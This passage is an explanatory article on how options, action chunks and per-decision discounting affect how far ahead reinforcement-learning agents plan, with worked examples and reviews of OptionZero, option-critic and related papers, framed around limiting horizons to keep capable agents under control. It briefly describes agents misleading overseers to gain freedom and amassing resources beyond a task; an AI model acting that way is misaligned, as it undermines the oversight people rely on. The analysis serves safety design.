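# Limiting how far ahead learned agents plan by grouping their actions in time

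## Planning horizons, options and action chunks

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions bring it a numerical reward. The agent acts at short, regular intervals, but the most important consequences of an action may come hundreds of intervals later. The agent's planning horizon is how far in the future a consequence can be and still affect its present choice.

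Researchers often let agents choose in units longer than a single time step, which is called temporal abstraction. The unit may be an option, which is a small behaviour with its own stopping rule, or an action chunk, which is a sequence of actions that the agent outputs together. It is not obvious whether such units shorten or lengthen the planning horizon, and the answer matters for how people might keep capable agents under control.

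The safety argument for short horizons is about incentives. Much of what people fear from a capable agent takes effort now and benefits the agent later, such as gathering more money or computing power than a task needs, or misleading an overseer today to gain more freedom next month. An agent that gives no weight to distant outcomes has less reason to do either. But it still has reason to deceive when the benefit arrives within its horizon, even if that horizon is only seconds long, and it will also neglect harms that arrive later.

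Most research on temporal abstraction has not aimed to limit how far ahead agents plan. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, lists faster learning and planning over long horizons among the benefits of temporal abstraction. The survey does link it to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, but through legibility. A person can more easily follow and correct a robot whose next action is "reach the stairs" than one whose next action is a force at a joint.

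### A robot that fetches a cup

Suppose a household robot has to fetch a cup from a shelf in the next room and put it on the kitchen table. It sends a command to its motors every tenth of a second, which is one time step, and the errand takes 20 seconds, or 200 time steps. The state is the situation at a given time step, including where the robot stands, where the cup is and whether the gripper is closed. Each motor command is an action, called a primitive action when it needs to be distinguished from longer units. The reward is a number that the designers assign to what happens at each time step, here 1 when the cup reaches the table and 0 otherwise. The robot's policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns the current state into an action or into probabilities over actions. If the next state depends only on the current state and action, the setup is a Markov decision process,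 the standard mathematical setting of the field.

The robot receives no reward for 199 time steps, so it cannot use the immediate reward to judge whether it is on the right track. It can use a value function, which gives, for each state, the total future reward the agent should expect if it keeps following its policy. A state in which the robot holds the cup a metre from the table has a high value, and a state in which it has just bumped into the fridge has a lower one, although the immediate reward in both is zero. An action-value function, written Q(s, a), gives the total future reward to expect after taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards.

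An agent could estimate values by finishing the errand and adding up what it earned. Many methods do not wait that long. They estimate a value from later value estimates, which is called bootstrapping. Q-learning, probably the best-known method of this type, corrects its estimate after every single time step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the state the agent has reached, the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available there, α sets the size of the correction, and γ is the discount factor. Suppose the robot stands in the doorway holding the cup and rates the command "forward" at 0.20. It moves forward, receives no reward, and reaches a state whose best command it rates at 0.50. With γ at 0.99, the term in brackets is 0 + 0.99 × 0.50 − 0.20 = 0.295, and with α at 0.1, the estimate for "forward" rises from 0.20 to about 0.23.

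Over many errands, such corrections spread the value of the delivered cup backwards from the table to the doorway, then to the shelf, and finally to the first command in the kitchen. Each correction covers only one time step, yet the trained robot's first command depends on a reward 200 time steps away. The amount of experience used in a single update is therefore a poor guide to how far ahead the trained agent looks.

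### The discount factor as a horizon

Training maximises the return, a weighted sum of rewards. The immediate reward has weight 1, the next one γ, the one after that γ², and so on, with γ between 0 and 1. If γ is below 1, these weights add up to 1/(1−γ), which gives a rule of thumb for the horizon in time steps. A discount factor of 0.95 corresponds to about 20 time steps and one of 0.99 to about 100, or 2 seconds and 10 seconds of the robot's time. Lefebvre and Durand (2025), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, call 1/(1−γ) the planning horizon. Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, interpret γ as the probability at each time step that the episode continues. Under this interpretation, 1/(1−γ) is the expected number of time steps remaining, counting the present one.

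However, discounting never reduces the weight of a future reward to zero. With γ at 0.99, a reward that comes 100 time steps after the immediate one still has a weight of 0.37, and rewards at that distance or beyond hold 37 per cent of the total weight. The cup, 200 time steps away, counts for 0.13. With γ at 0.95 it counts for only about 0.00004, but the best policy is still to fetch it, because nothing nearer gives any reward. (In practice, estimation errors may swamp so small a number.) The size of the reward matters too. With γ at 0.99, a reward of 1,000 that lies 500 time steps away, five times the nominal horizon, has a discounted value of 6.6, far more than the cup's. This is a problem for the safety argument, because the outcomes that would lead an agent into long schemes are presumably the large ones.

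A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 puts no hard limit on how far ahead rewards count. Ending the return after a fixed number of time steps can impose one, as can setting γ to exactly 0. Setting γ to 0 gives myopic training, in which each action gets credit only for its immediate reward.

How much performance is lost by shortening the horizon depends on the task. As Lefebvre and Durand explain, every problem with finitely many states and actions has a threshold, the Blackwell discount factor, above which raising γ further does not change the best policy. Below the threshold, they split the loss into bias, which comes from short-sightedness itself, and variance, which comes from planning with a faulty model of the environment and shrinks as data accumulate. With little data, a lower γ can reduce variance by more than it increases bias. Their results suggest that short horizons help especially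 where the agent sees only part of the state, such as a robot that cannot see behind a closed door. Where actions have no influence on later states, a myopic agent loses nothing. Designers therefore have engineering reasons to shorten horizons, apart from safety.

### Options

An option has three parts: an initiation set, which contains the states where it may start; a policy for acting while it runs; and a termination function β, which gives, for each state, the probability that the option ends there. For the cup robot, "go to the shelf" might be an option that can start anywhere on the ground floor, steers the wheels towards the shelf, and has β = 1 within arm's reach of the cup and β = 0 everywhere else. "Grasp the cup" and "carry it to the table" could be two more options.

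An option's duration is the number of time steps it lasts. Designers can fix the duration, for instance by stopping the option after 50 time steps, or let it depend on what happens by writing β by hand or training it with the rest of the agent. A constant β of 0.02 gives an average duration of 50 time steps but no upper limit, so a particular run may last much longer.

A second, high-level policy chooses among the options. In the simplest arrangement, call-and-return execution, this policy picks an option, waits until the option's termination function ends it, and then picks again. Each choice is a decision. If the robot needs 80 time steps to reach the shelf, 30 to grasp the cup and 90 to carry it back, the errand takes 200 time steps and three decisions.

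Decisions that last for varying lengths of time no longer fit an ordinary Markov decision process, in which every decision lasts one time step. They fit a semi-Markov decision process. There the environment answers the choice of option o in state s with two things at once, the state s′ in which the option ends and the duration τ, according to a joint probability p(s′, τ | s, o). The reward for the decision is the sum of everything the agent collects on the way:

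r(s, o) = E[R₁ + γR₂ + … + γ^(τ−1) R_τ]

where R₁ is the reward after the option's first time step and E stands for the average over possible courses of events. The state at the moment of choice contains all that is needed to predict what follows, and for that reason, as Klissarov and colleagues note, the standard algorithms and their convergence guarantees carry over from primitive actions to options. The formula applies γ once per time step; a designer could also apply it once per decision, with quite different consequences for the horizon.

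The usual argument for options is that they make long tasks tractable. A planner that chooses among five motor commands at each of 200 time steps faces 5²⁰⁰ possible sequences, a number with 140 digits. If it instead makes three decisions among five options, it faces 125. A planner whose model predicts the result of a whole option also applies that model fewer times to cover the same period, so errors have fewer chances to accumulate.

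Grouping actions makes an agent less flexible. A fixed set of options may leave out the best behaviour. Klissarov and colleagues give the example of a door that sticks and needs an unusual push and jiggle. A ready-made skill for opening doors may fail on it, whereas a policy over primitive actions could find the right movement. Call-and-return execution also commits the high-level policy to its choice until the option ends, even if conditions change. Deliberating more often makes an agent more responsive but takes more computation.

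### Action chunks

An action chunk is a sequence of primitive actions that a policy outputs at once. The cup robot might take one camera image and produce the next 50 motor commands, five seconds of movement, in a single pass through its network. The number of commands it then executes is a separate choice. It may execute all 50, or it may execute the first 10, discard the rest, take a new image and produce a new chunk.

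A robot that executes a chunk blind, without looking at what happens along the way, cannot react until the chunk ends. An option's policy, by contrast, receives the state at every time step. If someone slides the cup ten centimetres to the left while the robot is running the option "grasp the cup", the next motor command can take the new position into account. A robot halfway through a blind chunk would close its gripper where the cup used to be. Both units cover many time steps, but an option commits the agent to a behaviour, while a blind chunk fixes its particular movements. This matters to a person who wants to step in, because a robot running an option can respond to an outstretched hand partway through if the option's policy has learned to.

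### Four horizons in one robot

"Planning horizon" is a loose term, and the literature uses even related technical terms in several senses. Fedus and colleagues use "effective horizon" for a horizon set by the discount factor. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, whose work Lefebvre and Durand discuss, use it for a number of look-ahead steps. Klissarov and colleagues say that options give an agent a much shorter effective horizon, meaning that hundreds of primitive steps may shrink to a handful of decisions, although the task itself is no shorter. A reader who confused this last sense with the first would wrongly conclude that options make agents short-sighted, but the robot with three options still plans all the way to the table.

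The optimisation horizon is how far into the future training counts rewards when it adjusts an action. For the cup robot, it determines whether the first wheel command in the kitchen gets credit for the cup being on the table 20 seconds later. The discount factor and any fixed limit on the return set this horizon.

Some agents have an explicit planner, a procedure that tries out courses of action in a model before the robot moves. Search depth is the number of decisions this planner looks ahead. Three decisions cover the whole errand if each is an option, but only three tenths of a second if each is a motor command. A planner that looks only one motor command ahead can still take the distant cup into account if it scores the resulting state with a learned value function, because that value already includes the cup's reward. Capping search depth therefore does not change the optimisation horizon.

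The execution horizon is the number of time steps the agent carries out before it observes and decides again. A robot that executes 10 commands from each chunk has an execution horizon of 10, or one second. An agent following an option observes throughout, so for options the execution horizon counts only the time steps until the next decision. Shortening the execution horizon to a single time step makes the robot easier to interrupt but doesn't change its goal of fetching the cup, because it would decide ten times a second and choose to keep fetching each time.

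Internal planning is computation inside a trained network that represents future states or actions and uses them to choose what to do. For example, the robot's network would be planning internally if, as the robot left the kitchen, it already represented the angle of the cup's handle on the shelf and set a path to arrive on the right side. This could happen even if nobody had built a planner. Designers can set γ and the length of a chunk, but they have no setting for internal planning and can detect it only by examining the network. Setting γ to 0 removes one pressure towards internal planning, but a network that learned to plan in earlier training might keep the ability.

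Limiting any one of these quantities does not necessarily limit the others. Experiments are needed to determine whether it does in a given system.

### METR's time horizon

The "time horizon" in news about AI progress differs from these four and measures the difficulty of tasks in human working time. It comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines the 50 per cent time horizon as the time humans typically need for tasks that a model completes half the time, and puts it at around 50 minutes for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. METR times skilled people on a suite of mostly software tasks, has the model attempt the same tasks, fits a curve of the model's success rate against human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50 per cent. In May 2026 METR warned that its suite could not measure reliably above 16 hours, and its November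 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), adds far longer tasks and finds some capabilities still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns against reading a model's time horizon as the length of time it can act on its own. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The time horizon also doesn't measure a model's discount factor, its search depth or how often it stops to observe. It does provide some indirect evidence of foresight, because METR counts only coherent tasks. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, whereas a prototypical long task is debugging a complex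 system in which each repair exposes new faults. A model that succeeds at such work must cope with steps that depend on earlier ones. It might do so by looking far ahead or by responding well to each fault as it appears, and its time horizon would be the same in both cases.

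## Counting the horizon in time steps or in decisions

In the standard options framework, the discount factor γ applies once per time step. When an option lasts 100 time steps, the value of the state where it ends is multiplied by γ¹⁰⁰, which is about 0.006 if γ is 0.95. The agent makes one decision instead of 100, but rewards after the option are discounted as heavily as before, so options do not change the optimisation horizon set by the discount factor.

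In *Per-Decision Option Discounting*, Harutyunyan, Vrancx and colleagues (2019) treat this as a defect. They want agents that look far ahead, but raising γ increases 1/(1−γ), which makes learning and planning converge more slowly. They propose discounting per decision, so that the horizon grows with the duration of the options. They did not aim to limit horizons, so the points below about doing so are inferences from their mathematics.

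### A near goal and a far goal

Suppose an agent can reach either of two goals, and reaching one ends the episode. The near goal is 10 time steps away and gives a reward of 1, while the far goal is 40 time steps away and gives a reward of 3. The agent discounts each reward by a factor of γ for every time step it takes to reach the goal. With γ at 0.95, the near goal is worth 0.95¹⁰ = 0.60 and the far goal 3 × 0.95⁴⁰ = 0.39, so the agent chooses the near one. It would choose the far goal only if 3γ⁴⁰ were larger than γ¹⁰, which requires γ above about 0.964.

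If the agent instead has options that last 10 time steps each, the near goal is one decision away and the far goal is four. If γ still applies per time step, the goals are still worth 0.60 and 0.39, and the agent still chooses the near one. If γ = 0.95 applies per decision, the near goal is worth 0.95 and the far goal is worth 3 × 0.95⁴ = 2.44, so the agent chooses the far one.

The difference grows with the size of the map. If the goals are 100 and 400 time steps away and each option lasts 100 time steps, the per-decision values are still 0.95 and 2.44, but an agent that discounts per time step now needs γ above about 0.996 to prefer the far goal. For any γ below 1, a large enough map will make such an agent prefer the near goal.

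Harutyunyan and colleagues also consider removing discounting and maximising the average reward per time step over an endless run. This doesn't help if the agent stays forever in whichever goal it reaches, because a single reward averaged over endless time is zero for both goals.

A designer who wants to limit how far ahead an agent plans might choose a discount factor of 0.95 so that the agent prefers a reward of 1 at 10 time steps to a reward of 3 at 40. But if the agent uses options that last 10 time steps each and the discount is applied once per decision, the same factor makes it prefer the later reward.

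### Three discount factors in place of one

To count decisions, Harutyunyan and colleagues split γ into three. The reward discount γr applies at each time step to rewards inside an option. The transition discount γp also applies at each time step, but to the value of whatever comes after the option. The decision discount γd applies once, when the option ends and the agent chooses again. If an option lasts τ time steps and ends in state s′, a Q-learning agent corrects its estimate towards

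R₁ + γr R₂ + … + γr^(τ−1) R_τ + γd γp^τ max Q(s′, o′)

where the maximum is over the options o′ available in s′. Setting γr and γp both to γ, and γd to 1, gives back the standard framework. Setting γp to 1 removes τ from the last term, so the agent values the state where the option ends equally whether it took 5 time steps or 500 to get there.

Splitting the discount this way can give a later reward more weight than an earlier one. If options last 100 time steps, γr and γd are 0.95, and γp is 1, a reward on the last time step of the first option has a weight of 0.95⁹⁹, or about 0.006. A reward one time step later, at the start of the second option, has a weight of 0.95, roughly 150 times as much. An agent that could choose when its options end would gain by ending one just before a reward arrives, so training might shift option durations away from those the designer intended.

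In the two-goal example, the rewards counted on arrival, outside any option. If each reward instead came on the last time step of the final option, then with γr = 0.95 the near goal would have a value of 0.63 and the far goal 1.62, so the agent would still choose the far goal.

### The equivalent discount per time step

An agent with three discount factors is hard to compare with an ordinary one. Harutyunyan and colleagues prove, in their Theorem 1, that it assigns the same values as an agent with a single discount per time step, provided the rewards and the termination function also change. The equivalent discount is

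κ = γp (1 − β(1 − γd))

with β and γd taken at the state the agent has just reached. The formula comes from averaging over two cases. At each time step the option ends with probability β, in which case both γp and γd reduce the weight of everything later. With probability 1−β the option continues, and only γp does. The average factor is β γp γd + (1−β) γp, which simplifies to κ.

Suppose γp is 1 and the option ends with the same probability β = 1/d at every time step, so its mean duration is d. Then the formula gives κ = 1 − (1−γd)/d, and the rule of thumb 1/(1−κ) gives a horizon of d/(1−γd) time steps. The table compares this horizon with ordinary discounting.

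| Mean duration of an option | Horizon with γ = 0.95 per time step | κ with γd = 0.95 per decision | Horizon with γd = 0.95 per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 time step | 20 time steps | 0.95 | 20 time steps |
| 10 time steps | 20 time steps | 0.995 | 200 time steps |
| 100 time steps | 20 time steps | 0.9995 | 2,000 time steps |

The horizon is 20 decisions in every row, but for the household robot, with ten time steps a second, the last column runs from 2 seconds to more than 3 minutes. If designers fix the durations of the options, they can work out the horizon in time steps in advance. When the agent learns the durations instead, that horizon changes whenever training lengthens or shortens its options.

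A designer could keep per-decision discounting and still limit the horizon by setting γp below 1. Because κ can never exceed γp, the horizon can never exceed 1/(1−γp). With γp at 0.99 and γd at 0.95, this limit is 100 time steps, and mean durations of 1, 10 and 100 time steps give horizons of about 17, 67 and 95. Like any limit set by discounting, it is soft, because rewards beyond the horizon still count, but with less weight.

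At the other extreme, a designer might set γd to 0, so that nothing after the current option counts. This resembles myopic training only when the horizon is counted in decisions. The agent still takes account of every reward inside the option, which can last 100 time steps or a whole episode, and with γr at 1 it would weigh all of those rewards equally. It may therefore plan many time steps ahead if it can prolong the option.

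The theorem also changes the termination function, from β to

ζ = γd β / (γd β + 1 − β)

This is easiest to understand if we treat a discount as a chance of survival, as Fedus and colleagues do. An agent that ends an option survives with probability γd, while an agent that continues does not face this risk. ζ is the probability that the option ended, given that the agent survived. It is lower than β whenever γd is below 1 and β lies strictly between 0 and 1, so options last longer in the equivalent problem. With β at 0.1 and γd at 0.95, the mean duration rises from 10 to about 10.5 time steps.

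Rewards change too, because κ on its own would give too much weight to rewards late in an option, which the original agent discounts by γr. Harutyunyan and colleagues write the new reward as a product of matrices, which can be rearranged as the original reward minus (γp − γr) times the reward the agent expects from the rest of the option. Suppose an option lasts 10 time steps and gives a reward of 1 on the last, with γr at 0.95 and γp at 1. In the equivalent problem, the first nine time steps carry penalties that add up to 0.37, leaving a total of 0.63. This equals 0.95⁹, the value the original agent gives the option at its start. The long horizons in the table therefore apply to what happens after the current option, while γr still determines how steeply the agent discounts rewards within it.

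The proof needs two assumptions. Options must have a longest possible duration, which designers can ensure by stopping them after a maximum number of time steps. In addition, either γp must be below 1, or every option must have some chance of ending in a state where γd is below 1. Without these conditions, an agent with γp at 1 could run an option forever and never incur a discount on what follows. (The constant β in the table allows arbitrarily long options, but κ is below 1 at every time step there, so the values stay finite.)

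### Less variance in return for bias

A longer horizon usually means more variance, but Harutyunyan and colleagues found that raising γp can reduce it. An option may take 5 time steps on one run and 15 on another, even if it always ends in the same place. With γp at 0.95, the agent multiplies the value of that place by 0.77 on the short run and by 0.46 on the long one, so an estimate from a few runs depends heavily on which durations occurred. With γp at 1, both factors are 1, and this source of variance disappears.

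Their bound on the estimation error has the numerator

(γp^dmin − γp^dmax) w + γp^dmin v

where dmin and dmax are the shortest and longest durations, w reflects how much value lies at the end of an option, and v measures how much that value varies among the states where the option might end. For durations between 5 and 15 time steps, the bracket is 0.31 at γp = 0.95, 0.09 at γp = 0.99 and 0 at γp = 1. If v is small, as for an option that always leads to the same doorway, a high γp removes most of the error. If v is large, because the option might end anywhere from a treasure to a trap, random outcomes remain a source of error and heavier discounting can help. The bound also shrinks with the square root of the number of sample runs, so a high γp helps most when data are scarce.

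The method introduces bias, which Harutyunyan and colleagues measure against ordinary discounting at γr. Their bound on the bias grows as γp rises above γr and as γd falls below 1. The two changes can partly cancel, because a higher γp raises the weight of later rewards and a lower γd reduces it. They also give a formula for γd that cancels the bias exactly, but it does so by restoring ordinary discounting for each pair of start and end states, which brings back the old horizon. The longer horizon that the method was designed to produce is therefore itself bias by this measure.

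The first experiment used Four Rooms, a small grid world of four connected rooms. The agent had options for walking to the doorways and received a reward of 10 for reaching a goal. To make durations vary, the experimenters replaced half of the options' moves with random ones. They estimated a model of the options from a limited number of runs, planned with it, and measured the loss against the best possible plan, averaging over 100 repetitions. Bias dominated at low values of γp, but at reasonably high values the loss followed the shape of the variance bound and fell as γp approached 1. The advantage of a high γp shrank with more runs per option.

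The experiment closest to the two-goal example used grids of increasing size, with a reward of 1 at one goal and 2 at another. One agent discounted per time step, with γp below 1 and γd at 1. The other discounted per decision, with γp at 1 and γd below 1. Harutyunyan and colleagues scored both with a discount factor of almost exactly 1, so a delayed reward counted almost in full. The first agent's score fell as the grid grew, while the second agent's stayed the same. Both results held with a perfect model of the options and with a model estimated from only two runs per option.

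Finally, an agent learned by trial and error on a line of states. One side had a large reward, and the other had a series of smaller rewards that added up to more. The agent had one option for each direction, and each option ended at the next reward. Without noise, agents with γp above γr quickly found the better side even when γr was very low. With noisy rewards and unreliable movement, a high γp and an intermediate γr worked best.

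The experiments use tiny worlds with ready-made options, so they confirm the theory in simple cases but don't show how a large agent would behave. None of the agents learned its own durations. Harutyunyan and colleagues suggest learning the discount factors, or using them to discover options, as a next step. Such an agent's horizon would depend on durations that depend on training, and learned durations can drift towards a single time step or a whole episode.

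### A limit on decisions needs a limit on duration

Limiting how many decisions a planner looks ahead limits its search in time only if its options have a maximum duration. If a planner looks n decisions ahead and each option lasts between 1 and D time steps, its search covers between n and nD time steps. For example, a household robot that looks three decisions ahead, with options of at most 90 time steps, can search no further than 270 time steps, or 27 seconds at 0.1 seconds per step.

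D has to be a hard limit on duration, whether it comes from the termination function or from outside the agent, because a limit on the average is not enough. With β constant at 0.02, three options together last 150 time steps on average, but they last more than 300 in about 6 per cent of cases, and their total duration has no upper bound.

Even then, nD limits only how far ahead the planner simulates. Later rewards still count if the planner scores the last simulated state with a learned value function, but not if it only adds up the simulated rewards.

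### Planners that choose how long an action lasts

Chatterjee and Khardon (2025), in *Improving planning and MBRL with temporally-extended actions*, built a planner that adds up only the simulated rewards. (MBRL is model-based reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to predict what its actions will do and plans with the predictions.) At each decision, the planner chooses a primitive action and how long to repeat it, from one time step up to a maximum. The household robot might choose "drive forward for 1.4 seconds" as a single decision.

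The planner uses the cross-entropy method to choose actions and their durations, treating duration as another number to adjust, like the force on a motor. It starts with a rough probability distribution over them, draws many possible sequences, and simulates each one. It then fits a new distribution to the sequences with the highest reward and samples again. After a set number of rounds, the agent carries out the first action for its chosen duration and plans again.

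Chatterjee and Khardon still have to set the maximum duration. They do this either by hand or with a multi-armed bandit, a method for finding the best of several alternatives by trying them out. The bandit chooses among exponentially spaced maximum durations, whose number is the base-2 logarithm of the episode's length. Before each episode, it picks the maximum with the highest sum of recent reward per time step and a bonus for maxima it has seldom tried. Each maximum has its own learned model of the environment, because a shared model worked less well in some tasks.

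When the bandit picks D, the factor that is supposed to limit the search depends on what earns the most reward. The designer still sets a hard limit by choosing the list of durations, but that limit is the longest duration on the list, not the one currently in use.

Chatterjee and Khardon call nD the "maximal primitive horizon". The table gives nD for six of their tasks, calculated from the settings with the maximum durations set by hand. In Mountain Car, a car must rock back and forth in a valley to get up a hill. The last four tasks involve simulated walking or running robots.

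| Task | Search depth of the standard planner, in time steps | Search depth n, in decisions | Longest duration D, in time steps | nD, in time steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 100 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Mountain Car with several hills | 175 | 12 | 125 | 1,500 |
| Half Cheetah | 90 | 15 | 7 | 105 |
| Ant | 70 | 15 | 7 | 105 |
| Walker | 70 | 15 | about 31 | about 470 |
| Hopper | 50 | 15 | about 62 | about 940 |

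A planner limited to 15 decisions can look further ahead than one limited to 50 or 90 time steps, despite the smaller number, and in Hopper it can look almost 19 times as far. In ordinary Mountain Car, the upper limit nD is five times the 200 time steps that an episode allows, so it has no practical effect. The planner chooses the durations, so it may use much less than nD. Chatterjee and Khardon point out that two simulated courses of action with the same number of decisions can cover different lengths of time and so be discounted differently.

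In ordinary Mountain Car, the standard planner needed to look at least 60 time steps ahead, while the new planner needed only four decisions. In the version with several hills, the standard planner solved one of five courses. The new planner solved four of the courses in all five runs and the other in four of the five. It typically made about three decisions per episode.

A longer search alone doesn't explain the gain. When Chatterjee and Khardon extended the standard planner's search to 300 time steps, it still failed on the four harder courses. With two possible actions, there are 2³⁰⁰ sequences of 300 time steps, and random sampling seldom finds one that pushes steadily in one direction for long enough. Repeating actions removes most of the sequences that switch rapidly between actions, but it also removes some useful ones, and Chatterjee and Khardon acknowledge that the method won't help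 in every task.

In another task, a simulated car started facing into a U-shaped obstacle and had to find its way around it. The standard planner succeeded in all five runs when it searched 1,000 time steps ahead. The new planner, searching 75 decisions ahead, succeeded in four of five; in the other run, it found a way around but ran out of time. The experimenters then added 100 controls that did nothing. The standard planner would have needed about 4 gigabytes to keep track of its sampled actions and could not run with a 1,000-step horizon, while the new one needed 103 megabytes and succeeded every time.

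The planner also adjusted its durations to the task when it had to learn the model of the environment. With the robot arms Reacher and Pusher, it settled on short durations and made about as many decisions as the standard planner. In Hopper and Walker, durations varied widely within an episode. When the bandit chose the maximum duration, average durations fell during training and settled near those of the hand-tuned version. The planner didn't choose ever longer actions when it was free to, at least in tasks where staying upright or touching a target requires frequent corrections. Half Cheetah suited longer actions, and there the new planner matched the standard planner's score and cut training from 45 hours to 5.

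Chatterjee and Khardon discount per time step in all these tasks, so an action's duration doesn't change the optimisation horizon as it would if they discounted per decision. But the discount factor affected the durations. In a cave-like maze, they used separate factors for the time before an action began and the time steps within it. Lowering the first factor from 1 to 0.9 reduced the time steps needed to reach the goal from about 129 to 115, and the number of decisions from 19 to about 16. With the first factor at 0.99, lowering the second from 1 to 0.7 raised the number of decisions from about 20 to 23. A designer who lowers a discount factor to shorten the horizon may therefore also change how often the agent observes its surroundings.

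Two newer planners fix the total number of time steps instead of the number of decisions. In *Beyond the Next Step* (2026), a learned model predicts the state several time steps ahead in a single jump. The jumps may vary in length up to a maximum, but their lengths must add up to a fixed number of time steps, H. One version of the planner draws each length at random and cuts the last jump short if necessary. Fixing H limits how far ahead the planner searches more directly than separately capping the number of decisions and the duration of each.

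How an agent divides a fixed period still affects its performance. *SAGE* (2026) describes a planner that sets itself intermediate goals, tested on PushT, a simulated task of pushing a T-shaped block into place. When the planner covered 75 time steps with three options of 25, it succeeded in 76 per cent of trials. With five options of 15, it succeeded in 86 per cent because it could observe and replan more often. The order of the options also mattered. The planner succeeded in 84 per cent of trials with options of 25, 20, 15 and 15 time steps, but in only 70 per cent with the same durations arranged shortest first. At least in this task, then, a cap on duration that made the agent replan more often would have improved its performance.

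### Learning long actions inside a tree search

Chatterjee and Khardon's planner can only repeat an action. *OptionZero* (Huang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) lets an agent learn sequences of different actions and use them in its search. These sequences are action chunks, which the agent carries out without responding to new observations, though Huang, Peng and colleagues call them options.

OptionZero extends MuZero, a program that learns a model of its environment and plans in that model with Monte Carlo tree search. Before each move, the program runs 50 simulations. Each simulation follows promising branches through a tree of possible futures until it reaches a state it hasn't evaluated yet. A network estimates the value of that state, and the program uses the estimate to update the branches that led there. MuZero's branches are single actions, but in OptionZero a state can also have one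 longer branch that skips several time steps.

The longer branch follows the agent's most likely actions for as long as the probability of the whole sequence stays above one half. If the agent chooses the most likely action with probability 0.8 at every time step, three actions have a joint probability of 0.51 and four have 0.41, so the option contains three. A network learns to predict this sequence directly, and where it should stop. During training, the program compares the network's prediction with what the agent then did. The network learns the sequence if the two match and learns to stop if they don't.

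The designers set the maximum length L in advance. Under the one-half rule alone, an agent that chose each action with probability 0.99 would produce an option of 68 actions. Options can grow longer as training makes a policy more confident, but only up to L actions.

This happened in a simple maze where Huang and colleagues set L to nine. Early in training, the agent mostly moved one step at a time. By the end, it used four options to cover the shortest route, which takes at least 30 single actions. Three options could cover at most 27 steps, so four was the minimum. The reward encouraged this because the agent started with 200 points and lost one for every action or option, whatever its length. Penalizing each decision encourages an agent to make its decisions last as long as possible, even when, as here, the discount factor applies per time step.

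The main test used 26 Atari video games, with three training runs per game for each maximum length. One time step covers four frames of video. The scores below are scaled so that random play is 0 per cent and human play is 100 per cent. A maximum length of 1 is equivalent to plain MuZero.

| Maximum length L | Mean score | Median score | Mean length carried out | Share of choices that were single actions | Deepest search, average over games | 50 simulations × L |
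|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 922.72% | 328.40% | 1 | 100% | 49 time steps | 50 |
| 3 | 1,054.30% | 391.69% | 1.69 | 62% | 121 time steps | 150 |
| 6 | 1,025.56% | 329.77% | 2.03 | 69% | 198 time steps | 300 |

Longer options helped up to a point. With L at 3, the agent beat the baseline in 20 of 26 games. The mean rose by 131.58 percentage points, a relative improvement of about 14 per cent, though Huang and colleagues describe the gain as 131.58 per cent. With L at 6, the agent beat the baseline in 17 games and the median hardly changed. Huang and colleagues suspect that the model has trouble predicting the results of so many different sequences, particularly in games with many possible actions such as Bank Heist, where scores fell as L rose.

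The agent used single actions most of the time, but when it did use an option, it often chose the longest available. With L at 6, about half of all options contained six actions, and with L at 3, more than four in five contained three. In Pong, 48 per cent of all choices were six-action options, while in Private Eye, 97 per cent were single actions. A regulator or designer who knew only the mean duration of 2.03 would learn little about how long the agent sometimes acts without observing.

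The last two columns illustrate nD. Each simulation adds one new state, so 50 simulations can produce a chain of at most 50 branches, which covers at most 300 time steps when L is 6. The deepest searches came close to the limit with single actions and reached about two thirds of it with L at 6. Huang and colleagues conclude from this widening gap that a maximum of 3 or 6 is enough for Atari. That may be right for performance, but typical searches were far shallower than the deepest ones. In Hero, raising L from 1 to 3 to 6 reduced the median depth from 19 to 10 to 7 time steps, while the deepest search grew from 50 to 147 to 276.

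The discount factor stayed at 0.997 per time step throughout, which gives a horizon of about 333 time steps. OptionZero and plain MuZero both score the last state of each simulation with a learned value, so even MuZero, which searches at most 50 time steps ahead, takes account of rewards well beyond that. The longer options changed how much of the future the agent simulated but did not change the weight of distant rewards.

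In an additional experiment, Huang and colleagues let the agent search with options of up to three actions but carry out only single actions, so it observed and decided again at every time step. Its mean score was 1,008.15 per cent, about 85 points above the baseline. That increase was nearly two thirds of the gain from using options for both search and execution. A rule that forced the agent to decide again at every time step would therefore have left it with most of the benefit of its longer search.

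Huang and colleagues suggest a maximum length that grows dynamically as a promising direction for future work. If nothing capped that growth, a budget of 50 simulations would no longer limit how many time steps ahead the search could look. The agent would still discount rewards at the same rate per time step, unless its designers also switched to discounting per decision.

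## Option-critic: agents that learn when an option ends

OptionZero and Chatterjee and Khardon's planner choose how long their actions last, but only up to a maximum set by the designers. Option-critic has no such maximum. *The Option-Critic Architecture* (Bacon, Harb and Precup, 2016) describes an agent that learns from reward alone how to act within each option and when to end it. This makes option-critic a good test of whether learned durations settle at values a designer could rely on.

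### Learning the options and their endings

The designers choose only the number of options. The agent learns a policy and a termination function β for each option, as well as a high-level policy that chooses among the options. Every option can start in any state.

Suppose the household robot is running the option o, "go to the shelf", and arrives in state s′. Let Q(s′, o) be the value of carrying on with the option, and V(s′) the value of ending it and letting the high-level policy choose again. The option ends with probability β, so the value of arriving in s′ is

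U(o, s′) = (1 − β) Q(s′, o) + β V(s′) = Q(s′, o) − β A(s′, o)

where A(s′, o) = Q(s′, o) − V(s′) is the option's advantage. If Q is 0.50 and V is 0.55, the advantage is −0.05, and raising β from 0.1 to 0.3 raises the value of arriving from 0.505 to 0.515. With a positive advantage, raising β would reduce the value instead.

The termination function has adjustable parameters, written ϑ. Bacon and colleagues prove that the discounted return changes with these parameters at the rate

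− Σ μ(s′, o) · ∂β(s′, o)/∂ϑ · A(s′, o)

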